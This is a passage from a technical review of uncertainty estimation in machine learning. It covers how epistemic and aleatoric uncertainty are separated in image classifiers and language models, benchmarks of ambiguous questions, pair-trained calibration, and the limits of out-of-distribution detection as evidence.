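A follow-up by Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, proves that exact inference would not behave this way as data grow. Let $Y$ be the answer to a test question, $Y'$ a new training answer and $\Theta$ the parameters. If the two answers are independent once the parameters are known, then on average

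$$I(Y;\Theta)-I(Y;\Theta\mid Y')=I(Y;Y')\geq 0.$$

New data therefore never raise the mutual information on average, although a single surprising observation can raise it. Fellaji and colleagues conclude that the approximate posteriors are at fault, not mutual information. They also expect larger models to have more epistemic uncertainty, but this claim has less support. It rests on an inequality that compares a model with an average over smaller ones, and they concede that this comparison is hard to interpret.

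*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) offers an explanation for why apparent uncertainty falls as networks get larger. A wide network may behave like an average of many smaller networks, and averages differ from one another less than their components do. If single networks' predictions have a variance of 0.04, averages of ten independent ones have a variance of 0.004, even without any new information. In an experiment with groups of small networks fitted to four points on a curve, adding more networks to each group reduced the apparent uncertainty, including between the training points, where there were no data. The paper finds the same effect in random forests.

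Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that ensemble disagreement depends on how the networks were trained and not on the mutual information. In a linear model with two weights, suppose both start from random values with standard deviation $\alpha$ and the training examples involve only the first weight. Training fixes the first weight and leaves the second where it started. For an input that depends only on the second weight, the variance over the ensemble is $\alpha^2$, so raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 makes the variance 100 times as large.

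An exact posterior also has this problem, because with a prior of standard deviation $\alpha$ it gives the same variance. The prior's influence fades only where there are relevant data.

Young also describes the opposite failure, which is relevant to models that learn from examples in the prompt. If training succeeds completely, every network in an ensemble learns the same ideal predictor. For the coin whose bias could be anything, they would all give heads a probability of one half, so their disagreement would be zero instead of the correct 0.28 bits.

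Young gives a case where every new training example raises the average mutual information. This doesn't contradict the proof by Fellaji and colleagues, because the proof requires the answers to be independent of one another once the unknown quantity is known. In Young's case, the only quantity treated as unknown is how strongly a random function varies at the test point. The function itself remains random even when that quantity is known, so the answers still depend on one another.

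In Young's simplest example about the data test, all the training examples come from a region where the answers are coin tosses, but the test question comes from another region, where a hidden bit decides the answer. The mutual information stays at 1 bit however many such examples there are, and one observation from the other region reduces it to zero. Likewise, more English text would not teach a model what "kichwa" means. If a small share $\eta$ of the examples bears on the question, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $1/\eta$. A reference posterior should therefore stay wide when the added data are irrelevant to the question.

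## Can ignorance be told apart from a question with several right answers?

If the entropy decomposition separates missing knowledge from ambiguity, its two parts should rank inputs differently. Researchers tested this on image classifiers before testing it on language models, and the two parts often rose and fell together.

### Two estimates with almost the same ranking

In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) compared several posterior approximations on a toy regression problem and on photographs of faces labelled with emotions. Ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best overall. Flipout, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each weight, gave zero epistemic uncertainty for each of the five faces that human labellers disagreed on most.

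Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) later ran a larger test in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, using ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. They tested twelve methods that produce a set of predictions for each image, including deep ensembles, dropout and last-layer Laplace. For each method, they ranked the images by the aleatoric part of the uncertainty and again by the epistemic part. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, depending on the method. On the smaller CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

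Some correlation between ambiguity and ignorance is unavoidable, because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images, so a model also knows less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues measured true ambiguity by disagreement between human labellers, and put the unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the uncertainty of an ordinary network's prediction and the distance of an image's features from those of the training classes. That distance had almost no relation to human disagreement.

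De Jong and colleagues argue that correlated estimates don't prove that the separation has failed, because they prove that valid estimates of the two uncertainties must be correlated if the true uncertainties are correlated in the dataset. Their proof doesn't explain a correlation as high as 0.78. However, 0.45 may be too low a ceiling, since a handful of human labels measure ambiguity imprecisely, which weakens correlations.

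A better test changes one kind of uncertainty and holds the other fixed, as de Jong and colleagues did by shrinking the training set or randomising labels. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic part had a correlation of 0.97 with the errors due to missing data and only about 0.02 with those due to random labels. The aleatoric part should not have correlated with the errors due to missing data, but the absolute value of that correlation was 0.95.

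The epistemic part also failed when De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained network on CIFAR-10. The epistemic estimates were very small, and each part had a correlation above 0.9 with the kind of uncertainty it was not meant to measure. This result is the more relevant one for low-compute language model methods, because most of them start from a single pretrained model. However, it concerns averages over whole datasets, and the split could be better or worse for individual inputs.

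### Conflict, ignorance and what is left over

Wimmer and colleagues argue that part of the problem lies in the formulas used to measure uncertainty. Mutual information isn't highest under complete ignorance, so they regard it more as a measure of conflict between plausible models than of ignorance.

They also criticise the aleatoric term. For the coin whose bias could be anything, it is 0.72 bits, but the coin's true aleatoric uncertainty is 0 if it has two heads and 1 bit if it is fair. The term averages over what the observer believes, so it changes as the observer learns, even though the coin stays the same. When Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on growing portions of the data, the aleatoric estimate fell in three cases out of four. De Jong and colleagues, who gave the smaller portions more training passes, found that it rose on CIFAR-10. The estimate should have stayed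 constant, because the images were equally ambiguous throughout.

Another objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric parts. Someone who knows nothing about a coin should arguably have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both have a maximum of 1 bit, the aleatoric part must be zero, although the coin may well be random. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

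The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depended on the method. Classifiers trained to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones were tested on shapes closer and closer to squares, which mainly increases ambiguity. An ensemble responded roughly as expected, but a Laplace approximation attributed most of the added uncertainty to the epistemic part.

According to *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), entropy was still "arguably the most common" basis for such measures. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) replaces the entropy decomposition with variance and requires the variance to be calibrated, so that a stated amount of epistemic uncertainty is as reliable as a stated probability. For language models, the main development was a set of theorems and test questions from Tomov and colleagues.

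### Why entropy works when one answer is right

Tomov and colleagues prove two theorems about questions with only one right answer, $y^*$. For these questions, their measure of epistemic uncertainty, a KL divergence, reduces to $-\log_2 p(y^*)$, where $p$ is the model's distribution. Ignorance then means that the model assigns a low probability to the right answer.

The first theorem is that high entropy implies high ignorance. Suppose there are three possible answers and the entropy is at least 1.37 bits. Then no answer can have a probability above 0.6, because a higher peak would bring the entropy below 1.37 even if the other two answers were equally likely. The right answer therefore has a probability of at most 0.6, so the divergence is at least 0.74 bits. The guarantee weakens with more possible answers. With 101 answers, the same entropy allows a peak of 0.875, and the guaranteed divergence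 is only 0.19 bits.

The second theorem is that low entropy makes low ignorance likely. It can't be certain, because a model may be confident and wrong. Let $\delta$ be a threshold for low entropy, at most 1 bit, and $\gamma$ the smallest probability that the top answer can have below that threshold. Let $\bar L$ be the model's average loss, the mean of $-\log_2 p(y^*)$ over all questions. Then

$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{KL}\le-\log_2\gamma \,\big|\, H(p)\le\delta\big)\;\ge\;1-\frac{\bar L}{-\log_2(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(H(p)\le\delta)}.$$

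Every confident mistake adds a large loss, so a model with a small average loss can't make many. At a threshold of 0.29 bits, for example, $\gamma$ is 0.95 and each confident mistake adds at least 4.3 bits of loss. If 70 per cent of questions fall below the threshold and the average loss is 0.3 bits, the model is right on at least 90 per cent of those questions. With an average loss of 1.5 bits, the guarantee drops to about 50 per cent. This fits the results on trivia, where semantic entropy predicts errors well overall even though it misses every error that the model repeats consistently.

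Both guarantees also hold for ensembles. Mutual information is part of the averaged prediction's entropy, so a high value implies high entropy, which implies high ignorance. If the members are accurate, each has almost no entropy, and the mutual information nearly equals the entropy of the average. So on questions with one right answer, a good ensemble's epistemic score works for much the same reason as plain entropy.

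### Why it stops working when several are right

If a model answers the question about medication for type 2 diabetes by giving three drug classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.49 bits. How ignorant the model is depends entirely on the true distribution.

| True distribution | Divergence from the truth (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 |
| one third each | 0.10 |
| only the first is right | 1.00 |
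| only the third is right | 2.32 |

Any score calculated from the model's three probabilities is the same in all four rows. More generally, for any distribution $p$ over $K$ answers, the true distribution might equal $p$, which makes the divergence zero, or the only right answer might be the one with the lowest probability under $p$. That probability is at most $1/K$, so the divergence is then at least $\log_2 K$, or 1.58 bits for three answers.

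Low entropy is no more reliable than high entropy as a guide to epistemic uncertainty. A model that gives the first drug class a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each has an entropy of only 0.16 bits, but its divergence is 2.85 bits if all three are equally good answers.

The obstacle is not knowing how ambiguous a question is, rather than ambiguity itself. In an appendix, Tomov and colleagues consider questions known to have many equally good answers. For these, low entropy signals error instead of high entropy, because a model that concentrates on one answer must be far from the true distribution of answers. A score fails when it has to cover both these questions and questions with one right answer, without labels to tell them apart.

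For ensembles, the proof generalises the earlier case, in which the models are certain of opposite answers and the truth is an even split. The truth might match the averaged prediction, whatever the mutual information is. This objection is weaker than the one to entropy, because mutual information and the divergence agree on average if the truth is drawn from the posterior. The counterexample arises only in an unlucky case or when the set of models leaves out the truth. A set of three language models from different developers isn't guaranteed to include it.

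### Three thousand questions with known answer distributions

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with several right answers and a true probability for each. They adapted two existing sets, MAQA and AmbigQA, and marked the new versions with an asterisk. The construction had four steps:

1. Rephrase each question to ask for a single answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"
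2. Search 65 million short passages of English Wikipedia for those that contain both a keyword from the question and one of the right answers.
3. Have a language model check that each passage really states the fact.
4. Turn the counts into probabilities, and drop any question with an answer that never appears.

For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives proportions of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The finished MAQA\* set contains 468 questions, and AmbigQA\* contains 2,553. MAQA\* is more ambiguous, with an average true entropy of 1.6 bits compared with 0.9 for AmbigQA\*.

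The experiment used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. Tomov and colleagues estimated each model's answer distribution from 30 samples grouped by meaning. They then compared pairs of questions and measured how often the question with the higher score also had the higher divergence. This measure has the same scale as AUROC, but its target is the distance from the true distribution instead of a right or wrong answer. The table gives the range over the six models, except for the ensemble, where the range covers two groups, the three base models and the three tuned models.

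| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Entropy weighted by relevance to the meaning | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Small network trained on activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

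The ensemble was the most consistent method on TriviaQA but no better than guessing on MAQA\*. Performance fell steadily as the true entropy rose. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores dropped below 0.5, as expected if low entropy on such questions means that a model is missing valid answers.

Model size had opposite effects on the two kinds of question. From the 1-billion to the 27-billion version of Gemma 3, semantic entropy improved from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but declined from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues explain that the small model often doesn't know any of the answers and guesses widely, so its entropy reflects ignorance. The larger model knows more of the answers, and more of its entropy comes from the question having several right ones. If this trend continues, results from small models will overstate how well the method works on larger ones.

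### Is a model that always answers "oxygen" ignorant?

Wikipedia counts are a debatable standard of truth. Tomov and colleagues argue that a model trained on a corpus should approach the frequencies in it, and they show that models do come closer to the estimated distribution for facts with higher counts. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions and results. This agreement suggests that the counts are stable, but not that they give the correct distribution of answers to a request for one example. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would reach this distribution with unlimited data. When they allowed for error in the counts, the scores did slightly worse.

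The definition of ignorance matters more. Suppose a model always answers "oxygen" when asked for a component of the fire triangle. That is correct, but its samples omit the other two correct answers. Tomov and colleagues assign missing answers a probability of 0.01, which makes the divergence about 3.1 bits. A model that gives the only right answer to some other question 12 per cent of the time has the same divergence, but only the first model would satisfy someone who wanted one right answer.

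The model may also have learned all three components accurately. Instruction tuning often makes a model concentrate its probability on one answer, and the tuned models in the experiment had zero entropy on most questions, including ambiguous ones. Their average divergence was higher than that of the base models, but tuning seems unlikely to have removed so much knowledge. The experiment also sampled with each model's default settings, which can cut off unlikely answers and so raise the divergence without changing what the model has learned.

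Half of the negative result depends on how ignorance is defined. If ignorance meant the share of a model's answers that are wrong, the model that always says "oxygen" would have none, and its low entropy would be a correct signal. The other half holds under either definition, because a model that divides its answers evenly among three right ones has no ignorance, yet its entropy of 1.58 bits falsely indicates some.

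The AmbigQA\* results are also better than the paper's description, "near-random", suggests. When the task was only to separate questions with a divergence above 1 bit from the rest, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.75 on AmbigQA\* for the Gemma 3 12B base model, though only 0.56 on MAQA\*. Many AmbigQA\* questions have one dominant answer, so they resemble TriviaQA questions.

Tomov and colleagues did not test noise in activations or weights, variances from a reference dataset, or a Laplace approximation. Their proof doesn't automatically cover these methods, since most of them use more than the answer distribution. But activation noise is sensitive to near-ties, so there is little reason to expect it to do well on questions with several right answers. A test on MAQA\* would be easy to run.

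### Signs of ambiguity inside the model

The network trained on activations did poorly on ambiguous questions, but an earlier experiment suggests that a model's internal state does contain more information than its answers. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) compared "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one continuation, with "Vänern is", which has many. A small model may be unsure of the next word in both cases. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if a much larger model was confident about the same word, and otherwise treated it as aleatoric.

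They then trained linear classifiers on the small model's activations to predict the label. To keep the classifiers from relying on entropy, they compared only words on which the small model had about the same entropy. Classifiers trained on Wikipedia text reached an AUROC above 0.9 on Wikipedia text and above 0.8 on other kinds of text, such as code.

The two results are compatible. Predicting whether a larger model will be almost certain is easier than predicting an exact divergence, and Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues made the task easier still by leaving out borderline cases. They also had a label for every word of their text, whereas Tomov and colleagues trained on about 300 questions at a time from MAQA\*. The activations may well show whether a question has one answer without showing how far the model's distribution is from the right one.

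This approach takes fairly little compute, since it leaves the small model unchanged and needs the larger one only to produce labels. Its main weakness is that it counts the larger model's own epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric. It also can't be used on the strongest available model, because there is no larger one to supply the labels.

### What a second answer reveals

A second independent label for each input can supply the missing information without a larger model. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, illustrate this with X-rays. Suppose a model gives a probability of 50 per cent that a broken bone needs a cast. The scans with this prediction may all be borderline, so that doctors would disagree about each, or half may show breaks that clearly need a cast and half breaks that clearly don't, with the model unable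 to tell which is which. One doctor's opinion per scan gives an even split in both cases, but two independent opinions per scan distinguish the two cases.

| Opinions on the same scan | Borderline scans | Clear scans that the model confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Both say cast | 25% | 50% |
| They disagree | 50% | 0% |
| Both say no cast | 25% | 50% |

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. Their model learns from pairs of independent answers to the same input. It predicts the first answer, then predicts the second after seeing the first. A model that already knows the true distribution gains nothing from looking, so any change in its prediction indicates ignorance. Their measure for an answer $y$ is

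$$V(y)=p(y)\,\big[p(y\mid y)-p(y)\big],$$

where $p(y\mid y)$ is the probability of $y$ as the second answer when the first was also $y$. For the borderline scans, this is $0.5\times(0.5-0.5)=0$. For the confused ones, it is $0.5\times(1-0.5)=0.25$.

Let $q$ be the true probability of $y$ for one input. Two independent answers are both $y$ with probability $q^2$. Over all the inputs that the model can't tell apart, a calibrated model's probability for the pair is the average of $q^2$, and its probability for a single answer is the average of $q$. The formula subtracts the square of the single-answer probability from the pair probability, which gives the variance of $q$. This is the average squared distance between the model's probability and the truth. Unlike the Bayesian account, this needs no posterior and no assumption that the model could represent the truth, but it does require the model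 to be calibrated on pairs.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. They also made a harder version with scrambled image centres and extra classes. The table compares the actual squared error in the predicted label frequencies with each method's estimate of it.

| | Actual error | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, ordinary photographs | 0.053 | 0.014 |
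| Ensemble, harder version | 0.148 | 0.014 |
| Pair method, ordinary photographs | 0.052 | 0.054 |
| Pair method, harder version | 0.150 | 0.153 |

The ensemble's error almost tripled, but the disagreement between its eight networks stayed the same. The better of the two pair-trained networks, shown here, estimated its own error almost exactly.

They also trained a small language model, with 19 million parameters, to make statements about the digits of π. A request about one digit has many true replies, such as "That's an even number", so a low probability for a reply is no sign of ignorance. The model's confidence in a whole statement is the statement's probability divided by its probability after the model has seen the same statement as a first answer. If these are 0.05 and 0.5, the confidence is 0.1, and the theory allows up to 90 per cent of statements with that confidence to be false.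 The observed share of false statements was usually a little below this limit, and confidence filtered out false statements at least as well as token probabilities or clustering by meaning. Malformed statements sometimes got confidences far above 1, which a calibrated model would never produce.

These are the best results of any method in this section, but the method is not post hoc, because the model has to be trained on pairs of independent answers to the same question. Ordinary web text seldom contains such pairs, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for a large general-purpose model.

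### Correct on average, with several labels per question

The paper with the X-ray example extends the idea from two labels per input to $k$, and calls the resulting property higher-order calibration. A model with this property predicts a mixture of answer distributions that matches the true distributions of all inputs given the same prediction. Its aleatoric estimate then equals the true average entropy of those inputs. Two labels per input are enough if uncertainty is measured by variance instead of entropy. In general, the approximation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$.

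One version is post hoc. It groups inputs by an existing model's predictions and estimates the mixture within each group from the multiple labels. Suppose 70 per cent of the questions with a 50/50 prediction are truly 50/50, and the rest have one right answer that the model can't identify. Every question in the group then gets 0.7 bits of aleatoric and 0.3 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

The guarantee concerns the average over the group and doesn't identify which of the 50/50 questions belong to the 30 per cent. It is therefore consistent with the proof that no formula based on the model's distribution can recover its ignorance, even though the split depends only on the prediction. Finer groups, perhaps based on activations, could help, but they would require more labels.

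The method needs little computation but many labelled examples. The number required grows with the number of possible answers raised to the power $k$, the number of labels per example. With ten possible answers, two labels per example give a factor of 100 and five give 100,000, before multiplying by the other terms in the bound. The published experiments are on image classification, where the possible answers form a short list. Open-ended questions would first need some way to reduce the answers to such a list.

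### Suggesting an answer to the model

Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting in 2024 to get the benefit of pairs without training on them. The prompt includes a possible answer and then repeats the question. A wrong suggestion should change the model's answer more when its epistemic uncertainty is high. The score measures how strongly later answers depend on earlier ones. In a related test, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues gave the model a text and a candidate continuation, repeated the text, and checked whether the model copied the continuation. This test needed no labels and predicted the larger model's confidence better than chance.

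Both tests require only additional passes through the model. But a language model may repeat a suggestion for reasons unrelated to ignorance. Suppose it has learned that two drugs are equally good, but mentioning one raises that drug's probability from 0.5 to 0.8. Johnson and colleagues' formula would give $0.5\times(0.8-0.5)=0.15$, more than half the value for complete ignorance. Pair training, unlike ordinary training, teaches a model to use the first answer only as evidence.

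Tomov and colleagues included iterative prompting because Yadkori and colleagues designed it for questions with several answers. It scored 0.69 to 0.90 on TriviaQA, 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA\* and 0.56 to 0.66 on AmbigQA\*, almost the same as semantic entropy. Tomov and colleagues used ten samples for iterative prompting and 30 for semantic entropy, so a more thorough version might do somewhat better. But the similar scores suggest that a model's susceptibility to suggestion mostly reflects how spread out its answers already were.

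### Clarifying the question

Some questions have several right answers only because they are vague. In a method by Hou and colleagues, which Walha and colleagues develop further, the model generates clarifications of such a question and answers each clarified version separately. Differences between the answers to different versions count as aleatoric uncertainty, and only the remaining spread within each version counts as epistemic.

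Suppose "Who is the president of this country?" has two equally likely clarifications, each naming a different country. The model always gives the same name for the first country, and gives each of two other names half the time for the second. The pooled answers have an entropy of 1.5 bits. Of this, 1 bit comes from not knowing which country the person meant, and the remaining 0.5 bits is the average entropy of the answers to each clarified question.

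The method needs no retraining, but it multiplies the number of answers the model must generate by the number of clarifications. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) introduces CAELUM, a system that uses the same kind of split to build a set of candidate answers for each question.

Clarification can't help when the question is already clear. "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" needs no further detail, so a clarification method would assign 1.58 bits of epistemic uncertainty to a model that names heat, fuel and oxygen equally often, even though the model has all the relevant information. Tomov and colleagues chose questions with this kind of ambiguity, so they left clarification methods out of their comparison.

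*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) uses a similar procedure but the opposite labels. It varies the wording of a question while keeping its meaning, and calls the differences between wordings epistemic and the spread within each wording aleatoric. The fire triangle question correctly gets an epistemic score of zero if the model names the three components equally often under every wording. But the score is also zero if the model guesses evenly between "head" and "tail" for "kichwa" under every wording.

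## Does detecting unfamiliar inputs show that a score measures ignorance?

Establishing the true answer distribution for thousands of ambiguous questions takes a lot of work, so researchers more often test a score on unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs. They mix inputs from two datasets, one that resembles the training data and one that doesn't, and check whether inputs from the second get higher scores. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one.

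According to *probly* (2026), researchers mostly use this test to judge the quality of epistemic uncertainty estimates, since an input unlike any the model has seen is the typical case of ignorance. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) treats strong results as a sign that a method represents epistemic uncertainty well. Using CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar set, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three formulas for epistemic uncertainty and found that mutual information separated the familiar and unfamiliar datasets most reliably. It takes this as support for the wide use of mutual information, but warns that the result may depend on the datasets.

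### A new sum and an obscure schoolteacher

The inference from a high AUROC to the label "epistemic" needs three premises:

1. The inputs in the second dataset are unfamiliar to the model.
2. The model knows the answers to familiar inputs and doesn't know the answers to unfamiliar ones.
3. The score separates the datasets because of this difference in knowledge, and not because of some other difference between them.

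The second premise overlooks two kinds of question.

| | The model knows the answer | The model doesn't know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | What is the capital of France? | Where was Margaret Ellis, a village schoolteacher, born? |
| Unfamiliar input | What is 48,307 + 21,592? | At what latitude does the Cliteulata live? |

The sum has probably never appeared in any training text, but a model that can add will answer 69,899. The question about the schoolteacher looks like many other biographical questions, but the training text may not mention her. The Cliteulata is an invented creature from a dataset discussed below. If a test compares only questions like the first with questions like the last, a measure of unfamiliarity will do as well as a measure of ignorance.

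With a more realistic mixture, the measure of ignorance does worse. Suppose a score is 1 whenever the model doesn't know the answer and 0 whenever it does. If the model doesn't know a share $u_f$ of the familiar answers and a share $u_o$ of the OOD answers, the AUROC of this perfect score is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(u_o-u_f).$$

| Unknown answers, familiar set | Unknown answers, OOD set | AUROC of perfect ignorance score | AUROC of perfect unfamiliarity score |
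|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.40 | 1 |

The unfamiliarity score wins in every row, although it contains no information about which answers the model knows within either set.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives an example of unfamiliar inputs whose answers can be worked out. The task was to learn a function that repeats whenever $x^2+y^2$ grows by $2\pi$, from training data that covered 0.61 of one period. Anyone who works out the repetition can answer 56.3 per cent of the distant test queries, because they fall within a repeat of the training range. A detector based on the distance to the nearest training point abstained on all of these answerable queries. An ensemble of six networks had not found the rule, and its error was about as large on these queries as on the rest (4.43 and 4.21). Whether a model knew the answers therefore depended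 on what it had learned, which distance from the data doesn't measure.

The third premise can fail for trivial reasons. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), the familiar texts were paragraph-long film reviews, and the unfamiliar ones were a sentence or two long. When the score was the total improbability of a text, the AUROC was close to 0, probably because longer texts are less probable. For example, a familiar paragraph of 200 tokens at 3 bits each comes to 600 bits, while an unfamiliar sentence of 20 tokens at 6 bits each comes to 120. If the short texts had been the familiar ones, the length difference would have pushed the AUROC towards 1.

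### Unfamiliar to the method, familiar to Llama

Bergna and colleagues tested whether GAPA could detect out-of-distribution (OOD) text on Llama-3.2-3B. GAPA computes a variance for each activation from its distance to stored activations. For this test, they stored 12 million activations from the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103. Other passages from WikiText-103 were the familiar set, and passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, were the unfamiliar set. They removed formatting that would have revealed the source, such as extra spaces around punctuation, and scored each passage by averaging the mutual information at each token.

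They compared GAPA with the entropy of Llama's predictions after temperature scaling. To make this baseline as strong as possible, they chose the temperature that gave the highest AUROC on the test passages themselves. GAPA still did better with about 1,000 or more cluster centres. Last-layer Laplace, whose curvature estimate was close to zero, did no better than chance.

GAPA therefore detects differences between the two sources that no rescaling of Llama's predictions could reveal. But as Bergna and colleagues concede, the web pages were probably familiar to Llama and unfamiliar only to GAPA, so the first premise is probably false. If Llama's epistemic uncertainty is about the same for the web pages as for the Wikipedia articles, a perfect measure of it would have an AUROC of about 0.5, as in the second row of the table above, and a high AUROC would count against calling the score epistemic.

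If the stored activations had come from OpenWebText instead, Wikipedia passages would probably have received the higher scores, even though Llama's weights, and so its knowledge, would have been the same. A ranking that reverses with the choice of reference dataset fails the arbitrariness test. This experiment would be easy to run, and it would give better evidence than the original one on whether the score deserves the label "epistemic".

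The difficulty affects any OOD test on a language model whose training data is private, because outsiders can't tell which inputs are unfamiliar to the model. GAPA's score may still be useful for detecting when inputs no longer resemble a chosen collection, such as the questions a company's chatbot usually receives.

### Pictures and recordings from outside the training data

The first premise is much more likely to hold for small classifiers, because researchers train them and know what data they used. Bergna and colleagues stored activations from the actual training data in their image experiments. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, shown as a range where they tested four networks.

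| Training pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | Ordinary network | GAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.919 | 0.976 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.846 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.876–0.924 | 0.907–0.953 |

On the photographs, a more elaborate version of Laplace did better than GAPA for three of the four networks, but it took about 110 times as long to run on the largest network.

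The second premise also holds here, in an extreme form, because a network that can only name types of clothing has no right answer for a digit. The third premise remains open. GAPA's variance is designed to rise with distance, so the results show only that digits produce activations far from those of clothing. Testing whether the score tracks ignorance would require adding unfamiliar pictures that the network still labels correctly, such as shirts photographed in a different style.

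The best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs can also differ from the best score for predicting errors. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) trained 20 classifiers to recognise composers from piano recordings, then tested them on recordings from another collection. They silenced between 10 and 50 per cent of each excerpt and averaged over several computer-generated replacements for the missing audio.

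| Part of the uncertainty | AUROC for unfamiliar recordings | AUROC for errors on familiar recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (disagreement between classifiers) | 0.71–0.80 | 0.62–0.65 |
| Aleatoric (left after filling the gap) | 0.40–0.50 | 0.66–0.75 |

This favours mutual information from an ensemble, since the epistemic part of the uncertainty, not the aleatoric part, responded to unfamiliar music. But someone who chose a score by its OOD performance would have picked the weaker predictor of errors. There were only 100 familiar excerpts, so the difference in the last column is uncertain.

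### Do the detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier trained only on familiar data can't be expected to recognise inputs from elsewhere. Some detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. Neither measures whether the input came from the same source as the training data. For example, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane a dog if the picture contains the features it uses to distinguish the two animals.

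In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was tested with dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped, and a detector based on distance had an AUROC of only 0.537. Detectors based on label uncertainty made mistakes in both directions. Uncertainty was high for familiar photographs that show several objects, but no higher for pictures of striped textures than for ordinary familiar photographs.

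The same happened with a text model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Thresholds on the uncertainty scores that accepted 95 per cent of the familiar sentence pairs also accepted more than 90 per cent of the pairs from each of two other datasets. However, one of these datasets, SNLI, sets the same task with different sentences, so the model may have known many of the answers and been right to be confident.

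Li and colleagues also argue that, with unlimited familiar data, even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not detect unfamiliar inputs, because the posterior would narrow to a single model and epistemic uncertainty would disappear. They illustrate this with last-layer Laplace on photographs of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training data grew, the method's ability to detect other pictures fell towards that of the ordinary network.

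This is a good counterexample, but the reasoning doesn't cover every case, because adding familiar data doesn't always determine every parameter. In Young's two-weight model, for example, the second weight stays uncertain no matter how many examples involve only the first. So epistemic uncertainty reveals an unfamiliar input only when that input relies on something training left undetermined. A score that passes the data test may still get worse at OOD detection as the model learns.

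Detection can even improve when a model becomes less accurate. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar numbers come from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The score is how improbable a number is under a model of the familiar data. With the correct model, the AUROC is 0.86. Moving the model's centre extremely far to the left makes larger numbers always look less probable, which raises the AUROC to 0.92.

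### Certainty far from the data

A score that measures epistemic uncertainty can also fail an OOD test. Grünefeld and colleagues point out that a linear classifier can't have high epistemic uncertainty far from its decision boundary, even when the input is far from the training data. So they compared their score with a reference posterior instead of using OOD detection.

Suppose a classifier learns to tell ice from liquid water by temperature, using samples between −5 and 5 °C. The log-odds of "liquid" are $w$ times the temperature, and the posterior for $w$ has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The ranges below cover one standard deviation on either side of the mean.

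| Temperature | Log-odds of "liquid" | Probability of "liquid" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| −100 °C | −220 to −180 | practically 0 |
| 150 °C | 270 to 330 | practically 1 |

At −100 °C, far outside the training range, all plausible classifiers correctly agree on ice. At 150 °C they agree just as firmly on liquid, but they are wrong because the water would be steam. The epistemic uncertainty about the answer is close to zero in both cases. The error at 150 °C comes from assuming that there are only two possible answers, and the posterior is conditioned on that assumption. A score based on the variance of the log-odds would be high at both temperatures, so it would do well on an OOD test but would not distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

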